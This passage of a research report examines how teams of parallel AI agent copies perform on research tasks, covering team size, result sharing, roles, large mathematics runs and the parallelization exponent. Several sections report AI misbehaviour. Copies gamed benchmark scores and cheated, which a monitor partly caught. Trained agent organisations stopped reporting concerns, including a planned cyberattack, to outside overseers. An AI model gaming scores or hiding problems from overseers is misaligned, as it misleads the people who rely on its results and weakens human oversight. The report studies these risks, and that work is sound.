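Researchers at Meta and two universities manipulated diversity more directly in *What Does It Take to Be a Good AI Research Agent?* (Audran-Reiss, Armengol-Estapé et al., 2025). They used MLE-bench, a set of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model, and analysed 11,000 attempts by agents running on six language models. An agent started each attempt with up to five ideas, and the researchers measured diversity as the entropy of the model types it planned to train.

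Agents with more varied plans won medals more often, with a correlation of 0.57. Much of this could reflect the quality of their language models, since the stronger models both proposed more varied plans and won more medals. *FML-bench* (2025) points to the same difficulty. Agent designs that explored more widely tended to do better when they used the same language model, but diversity was not decisive when the same design ran on different models.

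Audran-Reiss and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment with one model, DeepSeek R1, on 22 competitions. They told some agents to vary their ideas, as usual, and told the others to produce similar ideas. The change in instructions made the ideas less varied, raising the share of competitions in which an agent's first ideas used at most two model types from 40% to 70%. The medal rate fell from 45.5% to 38.6% with one search method and from 47.0% to 38.6% with another.

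About half of the fall came from two competitions, both about converting written text into its spoken form. The agents with similar ideas repeatedly tried to train T5, a language model, and ran out of time. The normal agents sometimes failed with T5 too, but they had other ideas to try. Here diversity mainly kept agents from depending on a plan they could not carry out, and did not necessarily help them find a better approach. This benefit may shrink as agents become better programmers.

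The low-diversity prompt also removed a cue telling agents to start with a simple solution and move on to more advanced ones, which may explain some of the lost medals. The experiment supports spreading attempts across approaches, but it compared the ideas of a single agent that could see its earlier suggestions and did not test a group of copies.

### Whether copies should share their results

The August study's forum seemed to help, but the effect could easily be noise. When Chen, Wen and Kirchner removed the forum, so that the five copies could no longer see one another's results, the best sycophancy score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. They compared one run with the forum to one without, and differences between repeated runs were larger than this drop. In the same set of experiments, removing internet access but keeping a stored copy of the survey raised the score by 6.1 percentage points,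 about as much as removing the forum lowered it. Since losing internet access should not make a researcher better, changes of this size may well be noise.

Agents that shared results did better in other experiments too. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested agents on improving the training of a small language model, where a lower loss is better. Starting from a loss of 0.998, six isolated agents reached 0.9833 at best, while the full team, whose members shared their results, reached 0.9777. The isolated agents found solutions that were incompatible with one another. But the full team had the advantage of running more experiments, 71 to the isolated agents' 50.

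Agents that share models as well as notes can merge their work. *Athanor* (2026) describes four agents that post-trained a model together. They shared little until the operator told them, almost 16 hours in, that only the team's result would count. From hour 21, every new best version either merged several agents' models or built on a merged model. Of the 32 versions tested after hour 84, 28 built on training by all four agents. The team gained from combining its members' work, but by then it had few independent lines of work left.

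Sharing results does not prevent duplication either, because copies with similar instincts cannot learn from a record of finished work what the others are about to try. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents with shared notes that built the same two software features within 13 minutes. The second version of each feature did not improve the best score. For one feature, an agent had announced its plan, but the other had not reread the relevant note.

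A division of roles might prevent this. *AReaL-RSI* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of organising four agents that optimised kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. The agents worked independently, shared their experience, or shared it and also had specialised roles. A leader agent assigns these roles by giving each agent a different orientation, background knowledge and skills, but each still works on the whole problem. The leader shares successful findings freely but sends an unsolved problem to at most one other agent, so that the agents don't all get stuck in the same dead end.

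The table shows the final kernel's running time as a percentage of the independent agents' running time, so lower is better. GPT-5.6-Luna, the weaker of the two models, failed the third task in all three arrangements.

| Model and task | Independent | Sharing | Sharing with roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra, task 1 | 100 | 91 | 90 |
| GPT-6-Astra, task 2 | 100 | 87 | 74 |
| GPT-6-Astra, task 3 | 100 | 84 | 73 |
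| GPT-6-Astra, task 4 | 100 | 99 | 98 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, task 1 | 100 | 131 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, task 2 | 100 | 113 | 75 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, task 4 | 100 | 89 | 80 |

Sharing with roles was best in all seven cases. Sharing alone helped in five and made the result worse in two, both with the weaker model, possibly because it was worse at judging which of the other agents' findings applied to its own work. Zhou and colleagues did not test this explanation.

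The consistency is encouraging, but Zhou and colleagues did not repeat any runs, and the three arrangements may have used different amounts of computing power. The researchers also did not measure how much the agents' approaches differed or test roles without sharing. Roles may have helped by keeping the agents on different approaches or by giving them useful knowledge.

### One team, ten teams or a hundred agents

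*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) reports the experiment closest to the original question about team size. The experiment ran 100 copies of Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open-weight model, as 100 independent agents, as ten separate teams of ten, or as one team of 100. Team members shared a forum and had no manager. An automatic test scored every attempt, and only the best result counted. The 12 tasks included kernel optimisation, formal mathematics and several machine-learning problems.

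Ten teams of ten beat 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, with an average advantage of 27% across all 12. The researchers ran a single team of 100 on only four tasks, and the ten small teams beat it on all four, by 8% to 30%. On two of these, the large team did worse than the best of the 100 independent agents.

Wang and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. If the scores of N attempts are independent and follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best score is

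$$\mu + \sigma a_N$$

where $a_N$ is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100. On a task of classifying the nodes of a network, single agents averaged 52.1 points with a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 81.7. Teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the best of ten should score about 92.1. Sharing raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. A single team of 100 gets only one attempt, so it gains nothing from variation between attempts.

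The model correctly predicted the winning arrangement on nine of the 12 tasks. It predicts poorly where many attempts fail or scores reach a ceiling.

Sharing helped within a team. On the node task, an average team of ten scored 79.0, while the best of ten independent agents scored 69.1, and eight of the 12 tasks showed the same pattern. The agents built on one another's discoveries but also copied them quickly. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Wang and colleagues think this copying helps a small team but makes a large one converge.

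That may be why scores fell on all four tasks when teams grew from 64 agents to 100. But each larger team size had only one to five runs. The forum's index listed only the newest and unread posts in teams of 64 and 100, so the software may have caused some of the decline. The best team size also depends on the task, since two teams of 50 did best on the node task.

On three tasks, teams in which one agent assigned all the work scored below both leaderless teams and independent agents. The workers could not communicate with one another and had to wait for the manager, so the experiment does not show that leadership itself is harmful. The leader in Zhou and colleagues' system did not divide up the task but advised the other agents, who kept working in the meantime.

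This is the best evidence so far that a company with a reliable automatic test would do better with many small groups than with one large one. The small groups could have this advantage without having more original ideas, because ten attempts at the same idea can vary in quality, and keeping the best one would raise the score.

### What a score cannot measure

All of these experiments gave agents a fixed problem and a score to improve. None tested for disruptive work, which often changes what researchers try to measure. A copy that gave a good reason to abandon weak-to-strong supervision and study something else would have earned a PGR of zero. The experiments can show which arrangement of agents improves a known approach fastest, and sometimes which one finds a better approach, but not which would lead later researchers to redefine the problem.

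An extra experiment in the August study came closest to testing originality. Chen, Wen and Kirchner repeated the runs on sycophancy and power seeking, but allowed a method to proceed only if an AI judge with web search rated it as sufficiently surprising. On a scale of 1 to 100, the novelty of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas had scored 36 and 41. Part of the rise was to be expected, because AI judges both filtered the methods and rated the winners.

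When the copies were required to produce novel methods, they beat the earlier benchmark score on sycophancy and matched the one on power seeking. The researchers also tested the winning methods with Petri, an automated audit in which one model questions another over several turns. In that audit, the novel method was much safer than the ordinary one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Copies can therefore produce less predictable methods when an operator requires them to, and some of these methods are good. But finding a surprising training method for a familiar failure is still far from finding a new research direction.

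Scores can also mislead copies about whether a method is good. In April, some copies worked out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the PGR rose. Others tried many random starting points and kept the luckiest. In August, a monitor caught cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 methods, and none of the methods it caught became a winning method. The cheating was mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of a better score.

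Even a legitimate improvement on one benchmark may not carry over to others. One August team worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the text it is processing, targeting a single benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap there. On two other tests of the same failure, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model 11.9% worse on the other.

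One of the April team's best methods, which corrected the weak model's labels, had reached a PGR of 0.78 on a four-billion-parameter model. When the team applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, performance rose by only 0.5 points, which could have been noise. The method relied on the strong model's own preferences between replies, and on the production data these were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured the preferences badly, so a better version might still work.

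Searching directly on a large model seems to work better. In a later part of the August study, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours designing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The best result scored 65% on the alignment audit, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. The agent tested just over 50 solutions, so a company that searches this way can explore far fewer directions than one that uses small models.

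## How very large agent teams have been organised

The largest team in the machine-learning experiments had 100 agents. In September 2026 OpenAI ran a group about a hundred times that size, and the group solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The company's account describes fairly clearly how it arranged the agents, but it can't show which parts of the arrangement mattered.

### The Navier–Stokes run

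The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether the equations allow a singularity, in which a fluid that starts out smooth reaches unlimited speed in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. OpenAI's agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth outside force acts on a fluid at rest.

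According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and on 1 September they began using a new internal model to work on all the open Millennium problems and several easier problems. They divided the agents into groups of various sizes, and agents could message only others in their own group.

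The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that fluids always stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can break down, forming a singularity. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups and C and D to others, so part of the effort had to look for a singularity regardless of any bias in the model. This was a sensible precaution because copies of one model could all share the same bias. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the mathematician Diego Córdoba recalls that ten years ago nobody believed in a Navier–Stokes singularity, and a model trained on older papers might have leaned the same way.

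One of the easier problems concerned the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity (internal friction). Nearly 100 agents worked on it together for about 50 hours and proved that a singularity can form even without an outside force. The researchers then judged Navier–Stokes to be the most promising of the big problems, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution in their prompts. They switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it was ready.

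The researchers also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to pick out the most useful insights from each group and write follow-up prompts based on them. A group that received this guidance, with about 10,000 agents running at once, found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Since the Euler proof took about 50 hours, the final stage that built on it lasted at most about 38 hours.

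Work on Navier–Stokes used 2.7 million of the 4.9 million messages for all the problems, and about 130 billion of the 300 billion output tokens (words or parts of words). OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the computing had cost several million dollars. The software developer Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million.

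### One team or many

The three tests for copies (overlap of ideas, influence and control over testing) give different results for this run. Groups influenced one another only through the insights that OpenAI passed on, much as islands in evolutionary search influence one another through migration. Agents in the same group could message each other freely, but they may have been less connected than the group's size suggests. The agents working on Navier–Stokes wrote an average of about 48,000 tokens for every message they sent, so most of their effort went into their own work. No agent could have read more than a small part of the 2.7 million messages. OpenAI did not explain how messages travelled within the group, so the 10,000 agents may have behaved like many smaller teams.

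People chose the problems, assigned the versions, decided when to share insights and moved agents to where they expected success. Within those limits, the agents could probably test ideas freely, because trying out a mathematical argument doesn't require an expensive experiment that somebody has to approve. OpenAI asked for different approaches but published no measure of whether it got them, so how much the agents' ideas overlapped is unknown.

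The run was therefore a set of separate groups, one of them very large, and people chose the directions. It shows that a group of 10,000 can succeed under these conditions, but not that the group needed to be so large. OpenAI did not report a comparison run, such as 100 groups of 100 agents with the same Euler proof and shared insights. The model also improved partway through, so the timing of the success does little to show whether the extra agents caused it. *A Modest Proposal*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics website, called on mathematicians to demand that OpenAI document the agents, prompts and training data it used, partly so that others could adopt the method.

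### Where the approach came from

The proof owed a great deal to Córdoba and his former doctoral student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent several years on a method that most specialists did not use. They built an infinite sequence of layers, each a well-behaved solution of the equations, and combined them into a new solution with a singularity. The prize problem requires a smooth force, but the combined force was no longer smooth. Quanta Magazine reported that OpenAI's agents appeared to have overcome this obstacle, as had Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who were working on related equations with help from several AI models.

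This fits Wu and colleagues' pattern, in which a small team opens a direction and a much larger one extends it. But Buckmaster and Alpöge were extending the same work as a team of two, so the stage the problem had reached may explain more than the group's size does. The smaller group of agents may also have been more original. Bubeck said in a press briefing, reported by Scientific American, that OpenAI's model had solved the Euler problem using a totally different method from Buckmaster and Alpöge's, while its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to theirs.

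How the agents arrived at that method is in dispute. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their approach. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. But it says it cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

### What smaller efforts achieved

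On 6 October OpenAI released results on hundreds more open problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they came from an internal model, apparently the one behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results this time came from one prompt to one agent.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, counted 372 problems with results, out of about 4,000 that OpenAI had posed. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary computing on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly convert to between 1 million and 20 million tokens. If each failed attempt used as many tokens, all 4,000 problems together took between 4 billion and 80 billion, fewer than Navier–Stokes took alone.

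At least three of the October results were of the highest theoretical interest, so single agents can solve more than minor problems. But the comparison with September is loose, because OpenAI could report whichever of the 4,000 problems a single agent turned out to be able to solve, and a company that needs one particular problem solved can't choose in that way. If a company would welcome progress on any of thousands of problems, assigning one agent to each looks like a much better use of computing than assigning 10,000 agents to one.

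Two people also improved on the 10,000 agents' result. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November. They had the advantage of following OpenAI's proof, which had been public for ten weeks.

On the same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked on it with Claude. In a letter included in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Alpöge explains that he had the two of them combine two quite different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, then guided the work to the corresponding setting for the real problem. From there, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". One mathematician therefore chose the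 direction, and there is no sign of the competing groups that OpenAI used.

More than one copy of Claude probably took part, though the exact number is unclear. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. At an assumed ten tokens a line and 50 tokens a second, one copy would need 39 days to write it, even if it made no mistakes. Alpöge's timeline covers only 41 days, from an OpenAI result that preceded the work to the final theorem. Several copies may have divided up the formal proof even if a single conversation produced the main ideas.

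An earlier attempt on the same problem, in August, used an intermediate arrangement in which one copy of Claude directed others and gave each a written brief. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* contains the transcript of one of these sub-agents, which worked for three and a half hours. The sub-agent found that the suggested approach did not work, then used the same mathematical object to reach a new result by an approach its brief had not mentioned. Anthropic describes the result, which falls short of the Riemann hypothesis, as an unintended by-product of the original request. This is a counterexample to the pattern among agents that wrote research proposals under a leader, which seldom strayed from their assigned subjects, though Anthropic chose to publish it because it succeeded.

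### A connected team with a known route

Also in August, a team of Claude agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. Mathematicians had known the argument since the 1990s, so the agents had to work it out in full detail rather than find a new direction. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes a single connected team whose members posted statements to a shared graph showing which theorems depended on which. People occasionally commented on priorities but wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal.

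The graph let many agents work at once without much discussion, because an agent could use a theorem without reading its proof. The finished version has 29,511 theorems. Lean rejects invalid proofs, but it accepts a correct proof of a statement that doesn't help the larger argument, and agents can waste days trying to prove a false statement. Other agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewing another agent's estimate that one lemma would take days noticed that the proof needed a theorem the project had estimated would take months.

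So copies of one model can catch one another's errors, at least in a field with definite answers. The project also suits a connected team because, as with making code faster, every finished piece remains useful to everyone. It provides little evidence about whether such a team would have found Andrew Wiles's original strategy.

### Training copies to work as a team

OpenAI's and Anthropic's mathematics projects had no control groups, but a much smaller system provides the missing comparison. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as an organisation in which one agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists. All the agents have the same weights and differ only in their roles and contexts. They share files and a message board, and any agent can read a colleague's full working record.

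Training used a single shared reward, the total the whole organisation earned on a task, and adjusted the model equally for every agent's actions, regardless of who had contributed what. A time limit, which rose from two hours to just over five, made working in parallel worthwhile. Zarov and colleagues also penalised organisations that hired fewer specialists than their budget allowed, so the training does not show that the model would have chosen large teams by itself.

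They then compared an organisation with eight hires to three alternatives: one agent working normally, one agent that had to produce as many tokens as the organisation before submitting, and eight agents that worked separately. Another copy of the model then read the eight agents' answers and chose one. The averages below are calculated from the published scores on the 14 benchmarks on which all four arrangements were tested. JobBench tests professional work, and BrowseComp tests the ability to find obscure information.

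| Arrangement | Average score (%) | JobBench (%) | BrowseComp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2 | 21.4 | 19.3 |
| One agent with equal tokens | 55.9 | 33.0 | 20.7 |
| Eight separate agents and a selector | 55.5 | 25.2 | 35.8 |
| Organisation with eight hires | 56.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |

The three arrangements that used more computing scored almost the same on average, so most of the organisation's advantage over one agent came from using more computing. The organisation's main benefit was speed. Across 12 benchmarks, the single agent with equal tokens took about three times as long as the organisation. The eight separate agents took about 1.8 times as long, because the selector had to wait for the slowest one. These times assume fixed speeds for reading and writing, so they exclude delays from busy servers.

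The organisation did best where a task could be divided, as on JobBench, while separate agents did best where one of eight attempts often succeeded and the selector could recognise it, as on BrowseComp. Separate agents might have scored higher with an automatic test in place of the selector, which can share their blind spots. They kept up even though the training also favoured the organisation, with about 90% of the training tokens coming from teams.

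More hires did not always help. On a benchmark of olympiad proofs, the score rose from 23.8% for one agent to 45.2% with up to four hires, then fell to 39.0% with eight. On open-ended research and engineering problems lasting up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hires did slightly better than a single agent, and those with eight did slightly worse.

Models without this training usually got worse when working as an organisation. Nemotron 3 Super, which Nvidia built from the same base model, lost an average of 2.7 percentage points compared with working alone in the same software, and a larger model, Inkling Small, lost 5.2, while Avalon gained 3.6. Zarov and colleagues caution that the other two may have struggled with unfamiliar software rather than with teamwork. Either way, a company that connects its existing copies may see less benefit than one that trains them to work as an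 organisation. Lack of such training may also explain some of the poor results for large teams in earlier experiments.

### Hierarchy among identical copies

Early in training, every specialist in an Avalon organisation usually reported to the chief executive. Later, the chief executive increasingly appointed a lead engineer on software projects, and these leads rose from about 1% to 11% of hires. The leads were no more able than their colleagues, and Zarov and colleagues attribute the change to the time that communication takes. If every agent talked to every other, the share of time spent on coordination would be eight times as high with eight specialists as with one. It actually rose from 12% with one specialist to 30% with eight, close to what the researchers expect from a hierarchy.

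The leads wrote more of the software than other specialists did and spent less time coordinating. Colleagues read a lead's working record 15 times as often as another specialist's, and built on or tested the lead's version. The share of opening plans that divided a program among agents fell from 71% to 36%, while the share in which one agent built the program and others tested and reviewed it rose from 22% to 49%.

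This is an efficient way to produce one good program, which is what the reward measured. But training also gave the copies a reason to settle on a single version early, and no reason to keep developing a rival. An organisation trained this way would probably be better at consolidating work than at finding new directions, although Zarov and colleagues did not measure the variety of its ideas. A company could run several such organisations separately, as OpenAI did with its groups, and reward them for differing.

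Training on a shared reward may also make teams harder to supervise. In one test, agents could take control away from a human committee, and none did. Early in training, at least one agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run, but from the midpoint onwards, agents contacted the inspector or the committee in at most 7% of runs. In another test, the share of runs in which an agent reported a planned cyberattack fell from 77% to zero. In a third, about an unsafe product, reporting fell and then recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting declined because training never rewarded agents for reporting to anyone outside the organisation, but they did not test this. People who direct thousands of agents from outside, as in the Navier–Stokes run, would have to monitor the agents rather than wait for them to raise problems.

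## How much progress each additional copy adds

The parallelization exponent, λ, is the percentage by which research progress speeds up when the number of researchers working at once rises by one percent. If S is the number of researchers and nothing else changes,

$$\text{speed of progress} \propto S^{\lambda}$$

Doubling the researchers multiplies the speed by $2^\lambda$. At λ = 0.8 this factor is 1.74, so a year's progress takes about seven months. At λ = 0.4 it is 1.32, and the same progress takes about nine months. A thousand times as many researchers would work 251 times as fast at λ = 0.8, but only 16 times as fast at λ = 0.4.

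Trammell explains why doubling inputs has a different effect in research than in manufacturing. A company that doubles all its inputs can always build a second identical factory and double its output. But a second research team that designs the same algorithm as the first adds almost nothing, because anyone can reuse the first design.

### Where the values come from

Economists have mostly assumed values of λ instead of measuring them. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) uses 1 for its main results and 0.75 as a check. λ is hard to estimate from historical data because the number of researchers and the difficulty of their problems have risen together. Suppose a field has eight times as many researchers as it once did but advances at the same rate. It could be that λ is 1 and ideas have become eight times harder to find, or that λ is one third, so that eight times the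 researchers do only twice as much, and ideas have become twice as hard to find.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) gives a rough figure for AI, based on interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined replacing each employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, while compute for experiments kept growing at its recent rate. They guessed that this 900-fold increase in thinking would make AI progress 2 to 20 times faster.

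Those guesses correspond to an exponent between 0.10 and 0.44. The exponent for the number of copies alone would probably be lower, because adding copies creates coordination work that making a researcher think faster does not. The range is little more than informed opinion, since the interviews took place in March 2024, before agents could do much research, and Forethought found the interviewees through its own contacts.

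Company records do not yet provide a better figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that, by the company's internal measures, AI has not produced a sustained doubling of its pace of development. But Anthropic also judges the model far from able to replace its research staff, so the lack of such a doubling may reflect what each copy can do more than how well many copies work together.

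### Why returns diminish

The thousandth copy can be less useful than the tenth for several reasons, and reorganising the copies can address only some of them.

| Cause | Effect on an extra copy | What group structure can change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated ideas | It pursues a direction that another copy has already taken | A good deal, if groups start from different places or have different roles |
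| Coordination | It spends time reading, waiting and merging work | A good deal, through group size and rules about who reads what |
| Limited compute for experiments | It waits for chips | How the company shares out the compute, but not the total |
| Steps that must happen in sequence | It cannot start until an earlier step ends | Very little |
| Ideas becoming harder to find | It faces harder problems than earlier researchers did | Nothing directly, though a new direction may offer easier ones |

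λ concerns how many researchers work at the same time. It does not include the effect of ideas becoming harder to find, which depends on how far a field has already advanced. The two are easy to confuse in an experiment because a larger team reaches the harder problems sooner.

### Duplication alone

The coverage formula makes it possible to calculate λ for duplication by itself. Suppose n isolated copies each choose one of N equally likely directions, and progress is proportional to the number of different directions they explore. Let x = n/N, the number of copies per direction. When N is large, the number of directions explored is approximately

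$$D = N\left(1 - e^{-x}\right)$$

One more copy adds $e^{-x}$ directions, which is the probability that nobody else has chosen the same one. The copies so far have contributed an average of $D/n = (1 - e^{-x})/x$ each. The exponent is the extra copy's contribution divided by this average:

$$\lambda = \frac{x e^{-x}}{1 - e^{-x}}$$

This is about 0.95 with one copy for every ten directions, 0.58 with one per direction, and 0.16 with three per direction. The table applies it to the earlier example of 100 directions and to the version in which two favourites each attract 45% of the copies.

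| Copies | Directions explored, all equally likely | λ | Directions explored, two favourites | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.95 | 3.0 | 0.34 |
| 100 | 63 | 0.58 | 11.5 | 0.79 |
| 300 | 95 | 0.16 | 28 | 0.79 |
| 1,000 | 100 | Below 0.001 | 65 | 0.56 |

A constant exponent fitted to small teams can therefore be badly wrong for large ones. If all directions are equally likely, comparing 5 copies with 20 gives λ = 0.95. Extrapolating from that figure, 2,000 copies would explore about 1,400 directions, but only 100 exist. A company with a hundred thousand copies could make the same error if it relied on an exponent fitted to human teams of a few dozen people.

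With two favourites, λ falls and then rises as copies are added. The first few copies cover the favourites, and the next few mostly repeat them. After that, nearly all the gain comes from the one copy in ten that chooses something else, and those copies seldom duplicate one another until there are hundreds of them. A test on ten copies would therefore underestimate the returns to adding more.

A high λ also doesn't mean the copies are working efficiently. At 100 copies, λ is higher with the two favourites than without them, but the copies explore less than a fifth as many directions. The exponent λ measures only how fast the total grows, so a company should compare the totals too.

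In real research, the number of directions can grow. One experiment can suggest five new ones, which would lower x and raise λ again. The calculation is therefore most useful in the short period after a company sets thousands of copies to work on a problem and before any of them has results.

### What experiments have measured

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, measured how performance changes with both the number of agents and the time they have. Their system, built mainly at Meta, ran one to eight agents for up to 72 hours on 30 Kaggle competitions. Each agent had its own graphics chip and improved programs from a shared pool. The score, P, is the system's average percentile on the competitions' leaderboards. For N agents and t hours, they fitted

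$$P = 100 \cdot \frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = 0.973 \cdot \log_{10}(2.631t + 1) \cdot \log_{10}(4.854N + 1)$$

Both logarithms grow ever more slowly, so each extra agent or hour adds less than the one before. The table shows the measured scores, which have standard errors of about 3.5 to 4 points.

| Arrangement | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Four agents with a shared pool | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
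| Eight agents with a shared pool | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Eight agents without a shared pool | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The formula fits the results well overall, but it predicts that eight agents need only 11 hours to match what four achieve in 24. The measured scores for four and eight agents were nearly equal at both 24 and 72 hours, so the last four agents may have added very little.

Estimating λ from these results requires a definition of speed. One option is to compare how long one agent and eight agents take to reach the same score. By the fitted formula, eight agents match one agent's three-hour score in 42 minutes, which is 4.3 times as fast and gives λ = 0.70. They match its 72-hour score in 4.3 hours, which is 17 times as fast and gives λ = 1.35. The exponent λ can exceed 1 because the single agent's search stalls. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that eight agents search more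 widely, which keeps them from getting stuck on the same mediocre solutions.

Another option is to measure progress by g itself. The exponent is then 0.47 for one agent and 0.26 for eight, whatever the time limit. One experiment can thus support exponents from 0.26 to 1.35, so a forecast that takes λ from such a study should use the study's measure of progress.

The eight agents without a shared pool improved quickly at first, then levelled off near the single agent's final score. They also forgot their own previous attempts and began each new solution from scratch. The comparison therefore shows that agents need to build on earlier work, but not that this work has to come from other agents.

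Hambardzumyan and colleagues also used the formula to work out how to spend a fixed budget of C chip-hours. The best number of agents is

$$N^* = \sqrt{\frac{2.631}{4.854} \cdot C}$$

rounded to a whole number. A budget of 24 chip-hours is best spent on four agents for six hours, and one of 96 chip-hours on seven agents for about 14 hours. With four times the compute, a company should roughly double both the number of agents and the running time. They attribute this result to a design in which agents never wait for one another, and do not expect it to hold for other systems.

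The returns to extra agents may depend more on how a company organises them than on which model they run. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues switched from Gemini 3.0 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro, they kept the formula's team-size parameter at 4.854 and refitted the other two parameters using only runs with one or two agents. The formula then predicted the scores of eight agents to within about 3.6 points. Two models from the same family are a narrow test, but the finding supports measuring λ separately for each arrangement of copies.

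The Avalon organisations that Zarov and colleagues trained took about a third as long as a single agent with the same number of tokens to reach a similar score. They used up to nine agents, so this roughly threefold speedup corresponds to λ = 0.5, since $9^{0.5} = 3$. The exponent would be lower on very short tasks. On a set of long research and engineering problems, the organisations were behind a single agent at first, while they hired and planned, but those with two or four hires overtook it after about 0.4 hours.

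Agents also use tokens to coordinate. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between one and 32 agents build the same eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent fell as the team grew to about eight agents, then rose.

Their measure, tokens per agent, does not justify treating eight agents as the most efficient team size. The total number of tokens rose with every increase in team size, although the job stayed the same, so one agent used the fewest tokens to build each application. Tokens per agent may have fallen at first only because the fixed number of tokens needed for planning was divided among more agents. The rise after eight agents is more informative because it means the total was growing faster than the number of agents. These curves do not measure quality or speed, so they cannot give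 a value of λ.

Wu, Liang and Hu also designed a system in which a coordinator assigns roles and restricts messages between specialists. It matched other systems in quality and used about as many tokens, but took longer. A central coordinator can reduce messages only by making some agents wait.

Part of the problem may be that current models have little practice working as equals. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a clear request and a clear answer, but have trouble working together as lasting colleagues without a clear hierarchy. If training fixes this, the coordination part of λ will improve and today's curves will be out of date.

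### Steps that must happen in sequence

Even perfectly coordinated copies cannot start some steps until they have finished earlier ones. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they would have to find an improvement, install it and test it, usually several times over.

Training a model has to happen in sequence, since each update to the weights starts from the result of the one before. Suppose a project takes one copy 100 days, of which 20 are training runs that must follow one another and 80 are work that copies can divide freely. Ten copies finish in 28 days and a hundred in just under 21, but adding more can never bring the total below 20. The exponent, meaning the percentage increase in speed from 1% more copies, falls from 0.8 with one copy to 0.29 with ten and 0.04 with a hundred, even though the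 copies duplicate no work and send no messages.

Researchers cannot run every possible experiment at once, so they have to choose, and good choices depend on earlier results. Trammell points out that a model with ten trillion parameters of one bit each has $2^{10\ \text{trillion}}$ possible settings, and that just storing them all would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

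Trammell therefore proposes replacing the constant exponent with a ceiling. At any moment, the useful amount of research effort is the effort available or the amount that current "parallelization technology" can absorb, whichever is smaller. That technology includes faster chips, simulators that let researchers test many designs at once, and software for organising agents. Because identical copies are easy to coordinate, switching from people to copies could raise the ceiling a lot at once. But raising it further is itself a research problem, and the current ceiling limits how fast more copies can solve it.

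### Compute for experiments

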